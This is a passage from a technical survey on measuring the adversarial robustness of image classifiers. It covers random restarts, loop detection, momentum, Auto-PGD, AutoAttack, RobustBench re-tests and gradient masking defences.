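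Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained such networks and attacked each with three searches. The weakest was a single run with the usual settings for digits (40 steps of 0.01 in a ball of radius 0.3). The next used 200 steps of about 0.2. The strongest repeated the second search from 10,000 random starts, and an image counted as correct only if no run changed its label. The table gives the percentage accuracy on 1,000 digits.

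| Training | Weak search, 1 run | Longer search, 1 run | Longer search, 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4 | 29.1 | 4.1 |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0 | 93.8 | 88.9 |
| Adversarial training | 95.2 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| Adversarial training with logit pairing | 96.6 | 93.8 | 85.7 |

For logit squeezing, the better settings and the extra runs each removed more than 30 points. Neither change alone would have shown that the network had almost no robustness.

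The extra runs also raised the error rate for adversarial training from 7.3% to 12.0%. Adversarial training looked better with logit pairing than without it under one run of either search, but worse under 10,000 runs.

On CIFAR-10, better search settings lowered measured accuracy more than repeated runs did. Under the usual search, the logit-squeezed network kept 27.0% accuracy and the adversarially trained one 16.0%. A single run with 400 larger steps cut these to 7.0% and 7.6%, and 100 runs of that search cut them to 1.7% and 6.7%. The adversarially trained network was therefore the more robust of the two, although the usual single run had suggested the opposite.

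To see why the runs failed, Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss on a plane through an image, spanned by two random directions. Around many digits, clean logit pairing and logit squeezing had produced a surface with many local maxima, so a run stops at a small peak nearby, which is a case of gradient masking. They also recorded the final loss of 10,000 runs on individual digits. For some digits, only runs from a good starting point reached a loss above 2.30.

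A bumpy loss surface doesn't prove that a network is weak, though. For the network trained with adversarial logit pairing, the unperturbed digit was often at a local maximum of the loss, which makes it a poor starting point for the search. Yet this network kept 88.9% accuracy after 10,000 runs from random starts.

Sometimes a longer run is enough without restarts. Kannan and colleagues reported that adversarial logit pairing raised accuracy on ImageNet from 1.5% to 27.9% under a targeted attack, which aims for a specific wrong label. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the released network and found that increasing the attack from 20 steps to 100 already lowered its accuracy a great deal. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%. The network's loss surface was bumpier than a normal network's, so the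 attack needed more steps to succeed. Kannan and colleagues told Engstrom's group privately that the published figure came from other, unreleased networks.

### The chance that every run fails

Suppose that a damaging perturbation exists for some image and that one run from a random start finds it with probability p. The run fails with probability 1 − p. If the starts are independent, k runs all fail with probability

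(1 − p)ᵏ.

If each run independently succeeds with probability p = 0.6, five runs all fail about 1% of the time. With p = 0.001, a thousand runs all fail about 37% of the time, and it takes about 3,000 runs to reduce that to 5%. In general, a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3/p runs.

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) explains p geometrically. A run succeeds when it starts in the basin of attraction of a damaging perturbation, the set of points from which the search ends at that perturbation. For a uniformly random start, p is the share of the ball that these basins fill. In the one-measurement example with two maxima, p was 0.6.

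Repeated runs help because the best run is kept for each image, rather than the average. If p = 0.6 for every image, averaging ten runs gives a precise estimate of 60% success, while the best of the ten succeeds on nearly every image. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) follows the now common convention of running three restarts and keeping the network's worst result for each image.

Restarts help only where p, the chance that a single run changes an image's label, is neither close to 0 nor close to 1. If an image is robust, p = 0 and no number of runs will change its label. If p is nearly 1, the first run will almost always succeed. The chance that the first run fails and the second succeeds is p(1 − p), which is at most a quarter.

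If each run succeeds on an image with probability p, run k + 1 is the first to succeed with probability p(1 − p)ᵏ, which is largest when p = 1/(k + 1). The tenth run therefore helps most with images on which one run in ten succeeds, and the thousandth with images on which one run in a thousand succeeds.

For this reason one can't put the average of p over a test set into the formula. If half the vulnerable images have p = 1 and the other half have p close to 0, the average is about 0.5. Using that value in the formula would suggest that ten runs find nearly all of the vulnerable images, when they find only about half.

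Low values of p are most common among images whose smallest damaging perturbation is only slightly smaller than ε. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* used an exact solver to find the smallest perturbation that changes the network's label for each digit, then checked whether one PGD run could find any damaging perturbation in the ball. PGD nearly always succeeded when the smallest damaging perturbation was tiny, but its success rate dropped sharply as the size of that perturbation approached ε. The paper points out that someone could exploit this by training a network so that its damaging perturbations lie just inside the ball, which would make it look robust under PGD when it isn't.

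This is a problem when comparing networks. Training that pushes damaging perturbations towards the edge of the ball, but not out of it, lowers p for the images that remain vulnerable. A single run would then miss more of these images on the better-trained network and overstate its advantage.

### Curves that flatten above the true accuracy

Plotting accuracy against the number of runs is a good check, because a curve that is still falling proves that the search hasn't finished. A flat curve proves much less. Suppose that 60% of the images in a test set are robust, 30% are vulnerable with p = 0.6 and 10% are vulnerable with p = 0.001. The expected accuracy after k runs is

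60 + 30 · 0.4ᵏ + 10 · 0.999ᵏ per cent.

| Runs | Expected accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82.0 |
| 5 | 70.3 |
| 20 | 69.8 |
| 100 | 69.0 |
| 1,000 | 63.7 |
| 10,000 | 60.0 |

Someone who stopped at 20 runs would see accuracy fall steeply and then level off just below 70%, and would probably conclude that this is close to the true accuracy, which is actually 60%. Increasing the number of runs tenfold each time is more informative than adding a few, because k runs give almost no information about images with p far below 1/k.

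*Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) reports that the accuracy of a logit-squeezed CIFAR-10 network levels off at nine restarts, and cites this as a sign that the network withstands stronger attacks. But if each run has a 1% chance of fooling the network on an image (p = 0.01), all nine will fail 91% of the time. On their own logit-squeezed network, Mosbach and colleagues found that accuracy after 100 runs was a quarter of what it was after one. The two networks were trained differently, so this shows only that nine runs were too few to tell whether the first one was weak.

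A loss that levels off within a single run is even weaker evidence. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports 57.4% accuracy for a CIFAR-10 network under its usual search and 57.2% when the run was extended to 100 steps, so the search appeared to have converged. Marius Mosbach then ran 100 steps from 1,000 random starts, and the accuracy fell to 52.9%. Mosbach used a subset of 1,000 images, which gives a margin of error of about 3 points, so sampling alone is unlikely to explain the drop. Durgule recorded whole runs on 3,000 images of clothing for each of several small networks. The adversarially trained networks had similar average loss curves, but their robust accuracies differed substantially.

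One reason for plateaus is that random starts are less varied than they seem. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, drew ten uniformly random starts for each of 100 CIFAR-10 images and compared the logits that an adversarially trained network gave them. The average distance between two sets of logits was 0.38, so starts that were far apart as images produced nearly the same output.

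To fix this, they choose a random direction in the space of logits and take two gradient steps that move the logits in that direction before the normal search begins. This increased the average distance to 6.41. They then tested six published defences on CIFAR-10 with 20 steps per run, including the two extra steps, so that both kinds of restart used the same amount of computation.

Using 20 ordinary runs instead of one lowered the measured accuracy of five of the defences by 0.4 to 0.8 points. Twenty diversified runs lowered it by a further 0.8 to 4.5 points. The sixth defence's measured accuracy was 59.7% with one run, 56.5% with 20 ordinary runs and 39.5% with 20 diversified runs, which moved it from third of the six under a single run to last under the diversified runs.

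Twenty ordinary restarts lowered the measured accuracy of that defence by 3.2 points, at least four times as much as for any of the others, but still left it far above the true accuracy. When restarts lower a network's accuracy more than they do for comparable networks, there is good reason to try a different search.

Gowal and colleagues give another explanation for plateaus, using a classifier with one input and three labels. Moving the input to the left end of its range produces a mistake, while moving it to the right only brings another wrong label close to winning. The usual loss rises in both directions, so a random start goes left half the time, and two runs find the mistake with probability 1 − (1 − 0.5)² = 75%. If each run instead raises the score of a different wrong label relative to the correct one, two runs always find it. Gowal and colleagues prove that one run per wrong label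 is enough for any classifier whose logits are linear within the ball.

Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks are fairly close to linear within a small ball. Gowal and colleagues found that adding restarts to the ordinary search stopped helping on these networks, and that running the targeted version once for each wrong label did better than hundreds of ordinary runs. The gains were modest. On Mądry's network, 180 ordinary runs of 1,000 steps reduced accuracy to 44.5%, and the targeted version reduced it to 44.05% using the same number of gradient evaluations. On the digit network, whose logits are far from linear, the ordinary search did slightly better, and the number of restarts mattered more than the choice of loss.

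*Implications of Solution Patterns on Adversarial Robustness* makes a similar case for varying the search. When ε is well above the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label, the ball can contain infinitely many such perturbations. Some change a few pixels a lot and others change many pixels a little, and different combinations of loss and algorithm tend to find different kinds. Repeating one combination therefore finds mostly one kind.

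More runs don't always change a comparison. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares image networks that differ in their attention mechanism. Three random starts per image raised the attack's success rate on all of them, but the networks with the newer mechanism remained at least as vulnerable as the others. Two networks of similar design and training probably have similar values of p, so a single run misses about the same share on each. Mosbach's and Tashiro's reversals came from comparing networks trained in different ways.

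### Runs that go in circles

Many runs stop making progress long before they end. Doldo and colleagues noticed that PGD in an ℓ∞ ball often returns to a perturbation it has already visited. With a fixed step size and no momentum, each step depends only on the current perturbation, so the search then repeats the same sequence. If no perturbation in that sequence changes the label, more steps won't find one that does.

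Suppose the ball has radius 0.1, each step is 0.025, and the loss is highest when the first component of δ is at its limit of 0.1 and the second is 0.03. The first component climbs to 0.1, and projection holds it there. The second goes from 0 to 0.025, overshoots to 0.05, and then keeps alternating between 0.025 and 0.05.

Such loops are expected because each step moves every component by exactly η, up or down. With η = ε/4 and a start at zero, a component can take only nine values from −ε to ε. The number of possible perturbations is therefore enormous but finite, so a search must eventually repeat one.

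To detect a loop, Doldo and colleagues reduce each perturbation to a short numerical fingerprint by multiplying it by a fixed random vector. They store the fingerprints and stop the run when one recurs. On 12 adversarially robust networks, with up to 1,000 steps allowed per image, they got exactly the same accuracies as without early stopping.

The reduction in total steps varied widely between networks. It was at least 90% on four of the five ImageNet networks and 42% on the fifth. For one large network, the total fell from 29.1 million steps to 2.7 million, because the typical image that PGD could not break entered a loop after 82 steps. On CIFAR-10, the reduction was between 46% and 96%. On CIFAR-100, it was about 96% for two of the four networks but less than 2% for the other two, because most of their runs had not entered a loop by step 1,000.

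A simpler way to save more computation is to stop each run as soon as the label changes. On the robust networks, PGD typically took two or three steps to change an image's label when it succeeded, but Doldo and colleagues found that the PGD code in three popular libraries, including CleverHans, always runs every step.

An image may still be vulnerable even after a run on it has entered a loop. In the example above, the search never tries 0.03, where the loss is highest, and a smaller step or another start might still succeed. The steps saved by stopping at a loop can therefore be used for restarts. Doldo and colleagues tried this on the seven CIFAR networks with a budget of 500 steps per image, jumping to a new random point whenever a loop appeared. On four of the networks, the search typically entered a loop after 33 to 40 steps, which leaves room for 12 to 15 runs. The restarts lowered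 the measured accuracy of those four networks by only 0.25 to 0.34 points.

A dozen restarts gain only a third of a point, which may be another plateau rather than a sign that a single run is nearly enough. Doldo and colleagues also compared their single-run accuracies with those from RobustBench, a public ranking that uses several attacks together. The single run came within 1 point on all but one of the ImageNet networks, within 3 points on CIFAR-10 and within 7 on CIFAR-100. Where the gap is several points, the gain from restarts closes little of it.

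Loop detection doesn't carry over to PGA with momentum, because the next step depends on the velocity as well as on δ. A return to an earlier perturbation therefore doesn't mean the search will repeat itself. In an ℓ2 ball, the steps can also point in any direction, which makes an exact return very unlikely. One could stop a run when the error it has found has barely risen for some time, but this rule can end a search far too early, as it would have in the nearly hard linear case.

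## Momentum and step size in attacks on classifiers

Momentum adds surprisingly little to the error found when the tester has the network's gradients, although it is an obvious remedy for plain sign steps, which can cycle. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked 43 classifiers in an ℓ∞ ball with and without momentum. At the best fixed step size, momentum lowered the measured accuracy by an average of about 0.2 points. Choosing the step size better lowered it more, and changing the loss lowered it far more.

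### Momentum and unseen networks

Momentum became popular in this field for a different purpose. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* introduced the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM) to fool networks whose gradients the attacker does not have. The attacker computes a perturbation on one network and then tries it on others. Starting from δ = 0 and v = 0, the method repeats T times

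v ← μv + g/‖g‖₁, then δ ← δ + (ε/T) · sign(v),

where g is the gradient and μ is the decay factor. T steps of size ε/T can't leave the ℓ∞ ball, so the method needs no projection. But a component reaches the edge of the ball only if all T steps move it the same way. The experiments use μ = 1, which means that v is the plain sum of all the normalised gradients and old ones never fade.

The main experiment used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, ten steps and an ε of 16 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255. The table gives the percentage of images on which the attack changed the label, first without momentum and then with it. The last column averages over the three other normally trained networks.

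| Attacked network | Success on that network | Success on unseen networks |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 19.6 / 44.1 |
| Inception v4 | 99.9 / 99.9 | 26.6 / 55.6 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 99.6 / 99.5 | 27.1 / 60.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 98.6 / 98.5 | 23.5 / 49.1 |

Momentum roughly doubled the attack's success rate on unseen networks. On Inception v3, the attacked network, the success-rate curves with and without momentum coincided for every number of steps from 1 to 10 and every ε from 1 to 40. The attack uses μ = 1 because success on unseen networks peaked at that value.

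Perturbations made on one network and tested on another give a valid but weak lower bound on the second network's worst-case error. Perturbations made on Inception v3 with momentum fooled Inception v4 on 48.8% of the images, while a search using Inception v4's own gradients fooled it on 99.9%. A tester who has the network's gradients therefore gains nothing from perturbations that transfer better, unless those gradients are misleading.

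The paper suggests two reasons for the better transfer. Steadier directions may carry the search past small regions where only the attacked network makes a mistake. They may also make the perturbation longer in the ℓ2 norm. The second reason follows from the update, because a component whose gradient keeps changing sign moves back and forth near zero under plain steps but tends to keep moving one way with momentum. Neither reason implies a higher error on the attacked network.

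*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, from December 2025, shows the same split with newer methods. Its method, AdaMI, shrinks the steps over time and, instead of taking the sign of the velocity, divides each component by the square root of a running average of that component's past squares. On the attacked ResNet-34, ten-step plain sign steps succeeded on 99.6% of images, and MI-FGSM and AdaMI on 100%. On an unseen Inception v3, the rates were 20.6%, 36.8% and 38.4%, respectively. AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's package of strong searches, reached only 20.7% there. An attack can evidently be good at finding a network's own worst case without being good at fooling other networks.

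The paper also proves that AdaMI converges to the maximum if the loss is concave, and it justifies this assumption by the small size of the ball. The justification is weak, because restarts would not help on a concave loss, yet they cut the apparent accuracy of the logit-squeezed digit network by more than 30 points. Plots of the loss on the attacked network are more relevant to a tester than the theorem, and they show AdaMI increasing the loss faster than MI-FGSM.

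Momentum also cannot raise success rates much when they are already close to 100%. A fair test of its effect on the found error needs networks that resist many of the attacks, as Croce and Hein's did.

### Why a fixed step size fails

No fixed step size is good at both crossing the ball quickly and settling near a peak. With sign steps of size η, the search can't settle closer to a peak than about η. In the earlier example of a loop, the best value of one component was 0.03, and steps of 0.025 kept it alternating between 0.025 and 0.05. Steps of 0.001 would reach 0.03, but it would take 100 of them to bring the other component from 0 to its limit of 0.1.

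Croce and Hein ran 1,000 steps of PGD with momentum on four adversarially trained networks, using seven fixed step sizes from 2ε down to ε/100. The loss levelled off after a few steps, except at very small step sizes, which gave no better results in the end. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of how thorough a search was. A fixed step size also doesn't adapt to how many steps remain or whether recent steps raised the loss.

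Repeatedly halving the step breaks the loop in the example. From 0.025, steps of 0.0125 only move to 0.0375 and back, but halving the step again to 0.00625 gives 0.03125.

### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein's search, Auto-PGD, automates this. The tester chooses only the number of steps. The step size η starts at 2ε, and each step has two parts:

z = Π(δₖ + ηd)

δₖ₊₁ = Π(δₖ + 0.75(z − δₖ) + 0.25(δₖ − δₖ₋₁)).

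Here d is the sign of the gradient for an ℓ∞ ball and the normalised gradient for an ℓ2 ball. The first line is an ordinary projected step. The second line goes three quarters of the way to z and adds a quarter of the previous step.

The momentum is weak, since an update from two steps earlier keeps only a sixteenth of its weight. It is calculated from the change in δ that remains after projection, so a component held at its limit can leave as soon as the gradient turns inwards. This is one of the remedies for outward velocity described earlier.

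At set checkpoints, the algorithm decides whether to halve η. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves η if either of two conditions holds:

- fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- η stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found has not risen since.

After each halving, the search restarts from the best perturbation found so far. The long first stage with large steps explores the ball, and the later stages refine the best point. If η halves at every checkpoint, it ends at ε/128. A run of 1,000 steps stretches the same schedule, so its first stage lasts 220 steps. With more steps, the loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher.

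Auto-PGD still follows the local slope and can miss the maximum. In the one-input ReLU example, its first step from zero reaches δ = 0.1, the wrong edge. The gradient at that edge points outwards, so the attack stays there even when the step size is halved.

### Separating momentum, step size and loss

Croce and Hein used 100 steps and five restarts for every search. They ran PGD at three fixed step sizes, with and without the momentum term from Auto-PGD, so their results isolate the effect of momentum. The table gives the measured accuracy in per cent for three of the networks under the cross-entropy loss.

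| Network | Momentum | Step ε/10 | Step ε/4 | Step 2ε | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's, CIFAR-10 | no | 44.93 | 44.83 | 46.46 | – |
| | yes | 44.94 | 44.81 | 44.99 | 44.56 |
| Mądry's, MNIST | no | 90.75 | 90.88 | 91.97 | – |
| | yes | 90.37 | 90.29 | 91.03 | 89.40 |
| Feature scattering, CIFAR-10 | no | 67.38 | 66.79 | 57.31 | – |
| | yes | 67.40 | 66.50 | 61.15 | 62.03 |

On Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, momentum made a difference only at the largest step size. A plain sign step of 2ε moves nearly every component to the boundary of the ball, so the search tests almost only corners. The momentum update stops short of the corner and can land in between. Here momentum mostly compensates for a step size that is too large, whereas in the linear problems it mostly compensated for one that was too small.

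The feature-scattering network, a defence by Zhang and Wang, behaves in the opposite way. Very large steps work best on it, and momentum makes them less effective. Croce and Hein suggest that such defences distort the loss surface so much that a large-step search, which acts more like an informed random search, works better than climbing in small steps. No combination of step size and momentum reduced this network's accuracy below 57%, but Auto-PGD with a different loss reduced it to 37.3%.

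The simplest alternative to cross-entropy is the margin loss, the largest logit of any wrong label minus the logit of the right one. It is positive exactly when the network is wrong. Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides this margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 5, 4 and 1, where the first label is right, the DLR is −(5 − 4)/(5 − 1) = −0.25. Multiplying all the logits by ten leaves the predicted label and the DLR unchanged, but the cross-entropy falls from 0.33 to 0.00005, and its gradient almost disappears.

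Croce and Hein's results for all 43 networks give the following falls in measured accuracy when one changes a single part of the search.

| Change to the search | Mean fall (points) | Median fall (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Add momentum to PGD with step ε/4 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Replace the fixed step with Auto-PGD's schedule | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Replace cross-entropy with the margin loss | 4.42 | 0.36 |

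The second and third rows start from PGD with momentum and a step of ε/4. The means are much larger than the medians because most of the gains come from a few networks. Two networks account for 2.9 of the 4.4 points in the last row, and one of them fell from 85.7% to 0.5%. The margin loss did slightly worse than cross-entropy on 17 of the 43 networks. So all three changes are usually small on an ordinary adversarially trained network. The choice of loss matters most because it occasionally exposes a network that has almost no robustness.

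Step size can matter as much on an unusual network. With the DLR loss, one defended CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 61.4% under plain steps of ε/10 and 38.2% under steps of 2ε. Adding momentum changed these figures by less than a percentage point. AutoAttack later reduced the network's accuracy to 29.4%.

Momentum helped most on digits, where the average gain at a step of ε/4 was 0.5 points. Croce and Hein's plots also show that, for Mądry's digit network and one other, plain PGD reached a much lower loss than PGD with momentum. Accuracy reflects only part of such a difference, because a higher loss affects it only by changing a predicted label. A metric that averages the error itself, as ρ̂ does, would reflect the whole difference.

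The changes of loss have no direct counterpart for reconstruction networks, because the squared error is already the quantity of interest. Auto-PGD's search method would work on these networks without modification, since it needs only values and gradients. How much this would help is uncertain. On six robust classifiers attacked in an ℓ2 ball under cross-entropy, neither momentum nor Auto-PGD's schedule changed the accuracy by more than 0.1 points compared with a fixed step of ε/4. But a reconstruction network with ordinary training may have a much rougher error surface than those classifiers.

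Results from a method that changes several parts of the search at once can't show how much momentum contributes. Li (2021), in *Adversarial examples attack based on random warm restart mechanism and improved Nesterov*, reports an average attack success rate 9.27% higher than PGD's. The method uses Nesterov momentum, which also accounts for how the gradient is changing. But it varies the step size along a cosine curve and periodically resets it to a large value, and either of these could explain the gain.

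### AutoAttack and the re-tests

Since no single search was reliable on every network, Croce and Hein combined four into AutoAttack, with all settings fixed in advance:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, run once.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted form of the DLR, run once for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong labels.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label instead of the highest loss in the ball. It also runs once for each of nine wrong labels.
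- Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's output scores but no gradients, with up to 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Choosing targets helped a great deal. On 35 of 36 networks that classify photographs, nine targeted DLR runs found more mistakes than five untargeted ones, by up to 12.5 points.

Croce and Hein then re-tested more than 50 networks from 35 papers. On 48 of the 49 without a random component, AutoAttack measured a lower accuracy than the original paper. The median drop was 3.9 points, but 13 networks lost more than 10 points, and eight of those lost more than 30. One digit classifier's accuracy fell from 64.25% to zero. On the remaining network, AutoAttack measured an accuracy 0.03 points above the published figure, which came from a search with 180 restarts of 200 steps.

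The re-tests also reversed rankings. On CIFAR-10, one defence had a published accuracy of 68.7%, compared with 47.0% for Mądry's network. Under AutoAttack, that defence had an accuracy of 36.5% and Mądry's network had 44.0%.

These drops don't measure how much a well-run PGD search misses, because they reflect weak original tests as well as a better search, and some original papers used only part of the test set. The results for the separate attacks are more informative. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy below the published figure on 21 of the 49 networks, and the targeted DLR version did so on 45. The cross-entropy run was 89 points worse than the best of the four attacks on one network. The targeted DLR run was at most 12 points worse on any network.

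Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, was often the strongest attack on digits. Mądry's digit network kept 90.57% accuracy under both forms of Auto-PGD but only 88.56% under Square Attack. Two good gradient searches therefore gave accuracy estimates that agreed to the second decimal but were both at least 2 points too high. This doesn't contradict Mądry's conjecture, which concerned searches that use gradients.

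Croce and Hein also report nine results for networks with a random component. For three of these, they averaged 20 gradients at each step to reduce the noise. The other six cover three versions of one defence, each at two values of ε. For these, they attacked one version without averaging, because its randomness had little influence, and reused the resulting perturbations on the other two. All nine accuracies were lower than the published figures, seven of them by more than 10 points.

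### Newer losses and single runs

*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested the loss and the search method separately on 29 of the most robust networks then available. Its probability margin loss is the highest probability the network gives any wrong label minus the probability it gives the right one.

In the earlier ten-label example, cross-entropy was higher at a point the network classified correctly than at one it misclassified. The probability margin is 0.08 − 0.30 = −0.22 at the first point and 0.50 − 0.45 = +0.05 at the second, so it is higher at the misclassified point.

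With cross-entropy as the loss, replacing PGD with Auto-PGD changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points on any of the 29 networks. Keeping PGD but replacing cross-entropy with the probability margin lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 8.4 points. Older losses can achieve much of that reduction. The probability margin lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points more than the best of cross-entropy, DLR and the ordinary margin.

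The full method, the Probability Margin Attack (PMA), also changes the search by splitting a single run of 100 steps into two stages. The first 25 steps lower the probability of the right label, and the next 75 maximise the margin. In each stage the step size falls from 2ε towards zero along a cosine curve. These changes lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1.1 points more than PGD with the same loss. PMA found more errors than Auto-PGD even though it lacks Auto-PGD's momentum term.

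A single PMA run came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on all 29 networks and took about 3% of the time. When Xie and colleagues split the 100 steps into five runs of 20, the measured accuracy rose by 0.2 to 0.5 points on the six networks they tried, so one long run found more errors in the same number of steps. These results are good evidence for running a search once, but only with a well-chosen loss and on adversarially trained networks.

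Xie and colleagues also tried Adam, which Genzel and colleagues had used on reconstruction networks. On six classifiers, eight attacks all found fewer mistakes with Adam than with sign steps. The comparison used only one learning rate and kept the perturbation inside the ball with a smooth function instead of projection, so it provides little evidence about how Adam performs with projection in an ℓ2 ball.

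Al-Najjar and Jelasity make a simpler change to the loss in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (April 2026). They keep Auto-PGD's step rule and momentum but use cross-entropy for the initial gradient and the DLR loss afterwards. On one CIFAR-10 network, this lowered accuracy under attack to 67.67%, from 68.23% with the DLR loss alone. Using the losses in the opposite order gave 69.55%.

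A refined version first takes a few steps that push the image away from its tenth most likely label. It reached 67.44%, while nine targeted runs reached 67.29% but took seven times as long. On 11 of 12 networks, the refined version was within 0.2 points of the targeted runs, and on the other the gap was 0.7 points. The step rule and momentum stayed the same, so these gains come from the choice of loss, including its effect on where the main search begins.

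### A million images

A single-run attack that takes little compute makes very large tests possible. Xie and colleagues collected a million captioned web images, which they call CC1M, and attacked five leading ImageNet networks on them. The images have no ImageNet labels, so an attack counted as successful if it changed the label the network gave the unperturbed image. By this measure, robustness was above 59% on the ImageNet test images and below 19% on CC1M.

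This difference probably comes from the kind of image tested. Many web pictures show things outside ImageNet's categories, so the network's label for them may be little more than a guess, which a small perturbation can easily change. Xie and colleagues describe the difference as a gap between small-scale and large-scale evaluation, but the number of images can't explain it, because a random sample of 10,000 from the same million would estimate the same percentage with a margin of error below 1 point.

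The choice of loss mattered more on these images than on ImageNet. Measured robustness was 3.6 to 11.9 points lower under PMA than under PGD with cross-entropy. A mixed classifier ranked first of the five networks under PGD with cross-entropy, at 29.5% against 22.8% for the next, but second under PMA, at 17.4%. Running AutoAttack on the full million images would have taken months, so Xie and colleagues ran it on 10,000 of them, where its results were within 0.8 points of PMA's.

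### RobustBench

AutoAttack is the standard test for the public ranking RobustBench. *RobustBench* (2021) describes evaluations of more than 120 networks and invites outside researchers to submit attacks designed for a particular network, so that new defences don't just adapt to AutoAttack. AutoAttack also flags results that may overstate robustness. According to RobustBench's documentation, the figure of interest for each network is its best known robust accuracy, the lowest that any accepted test has found.

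In about 2024, the top two networks in the CIFAR-10 ranking had accuracies of 71.07% and 70.69% (Carlini, *Initial Query*). The highest accuracy in Croce and Hein's re-tests at the same ε was 59.5%, so robustness to strong searches had improved considerably in four years.

Small optimisation errors can still change how networks rank. Xie and colleagues combined PMA with 16 other attacks and tested the ten leading CIFAR-10 networks. For nine of them, measured robust accuracy was less than 0.2 points below AutoAttack's estimate. The tenth, a mixed classifier, dropped 0.99 points and fell from third place to fifth.

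## Defences whose gradients misled the search

The leading networks on RobustBench lose little accuracy when the search improves, but many other defences have lost nearly all of theirs because their gradients were zero, random or misleading and gave the search nothing useful to follow. Researchers call this gradient masking. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, stresses that masking can make a search fail without removing any damaging perturbations. The error found by the search can then stay near the ordinary error even when the worst-case error is far higher.

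### Step functions, randomness and long computations

Some defences pass the image through a step function before classifying it. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the pixel to 0.69 changes nothing, and raising it past 0.7 flips one digit. The encoding's slope is zero almost everywhere, so backpropagation returns zero even though a modest change to the pixel alters the network's input.

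*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The forward pass runs the real network, and the backward pass replaces the step whose gradient is missing or misleading with a smooth function that behaves similarly. If the step only cleans up the image, the identity function is often close enough.

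Suppose a defence rounds a pixel to the nearest tenth, and the rest of the network has a slope of 3 at that point. The slope of the whole network is zero, but BPDA uses 3, so the search keeps raising the pixel. A pixel that starts at 0.52 soon passes 0.55, and its rounded value jumps from 0.5 to 0.6. The search uses an inexact gradient, but it measures the error exactly, with a forward pass through the real network.

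Other defences add random noise or random resizing, so the gradient differs on every pass. An attack can counter this by averaging the gradient over many draws, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Suppose one component of the gradient averages 1, and a single pass adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5. A sign step then goes the right way 58% of the time, and averaging 100 passes raises this to 98%. Momentum also averages out noise, but less effectively. With μ = 0.9 and an average gradient that hardly changes between steps, the velocity has the right sign about 81% of the time.

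Randomness also makes it unsafe to keep the perturbation with the highest error in a run, since that error may come from a lucky draw. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested a classifier that mislabelled unperturbed images 5% to 10% of the time by chance. At 5%, a run of 100 steps that never changed the image would still have a 99% chance of producing at least one mistake. The tester therefore has to measure the error of the chosen perturbation again on fresh draws.

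Gradients can also vanish or explode in a long computation. PixelDefend, for example, uses a generative network to clean up the image step by step before classifying it. If each of 100 steps halved the gradient, it would be about 10³⁰ times smaller by the time it reached the input. BPDA avoids this by skipping the long computation on the backward pass. An attack can also search only among images that the clean-up leaves unchanged, so that it doesn't need to differentiate through the clean-up.

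### A loss that rounds to zero

The computed gradient of cross-entropy can be zero even on a network with no step functions or randomness. If a two-label classifier gives the right label a logit 110 higher than the other label's, the other label's probability is about e⁻¹¹⁰, or 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds this probability to 0 and the right label's to 1, which makes the gradient 0.

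The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the list of predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the entry for the right label. Here the probabilities are (1, 0), so the gradient is (1 − 1, 0) = (0, 0). Backpropagation multiplies this by the network's derivatives, so every component of the input gradient is exactly zero.

In the search algorithm, g is then 0, so the velocity stays at its initial value of 0 and δ never moves. Taking more steps or increasing the step size or momentum doesn't change this, and normalising the gradient means dividing zero by zero. A random start helps only if it lands where the lead is below about 104, because the smaller probability no longer rounds to zero there.

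Rounding already distorts the gradient at smaller leads. At a lead of 50, the computer can still represent the wrong label's probability, 2 × 10⁻²², but it rounds the right label's to 1. The computed gradient is therefore (0, 2 × 10⁻²²) instead of (−2 × 10⁻²², 2 × 10⁻²²). Sign steps can still use this gradient, but they are chosen only to raise the wrong logit, not also to lower the right one.

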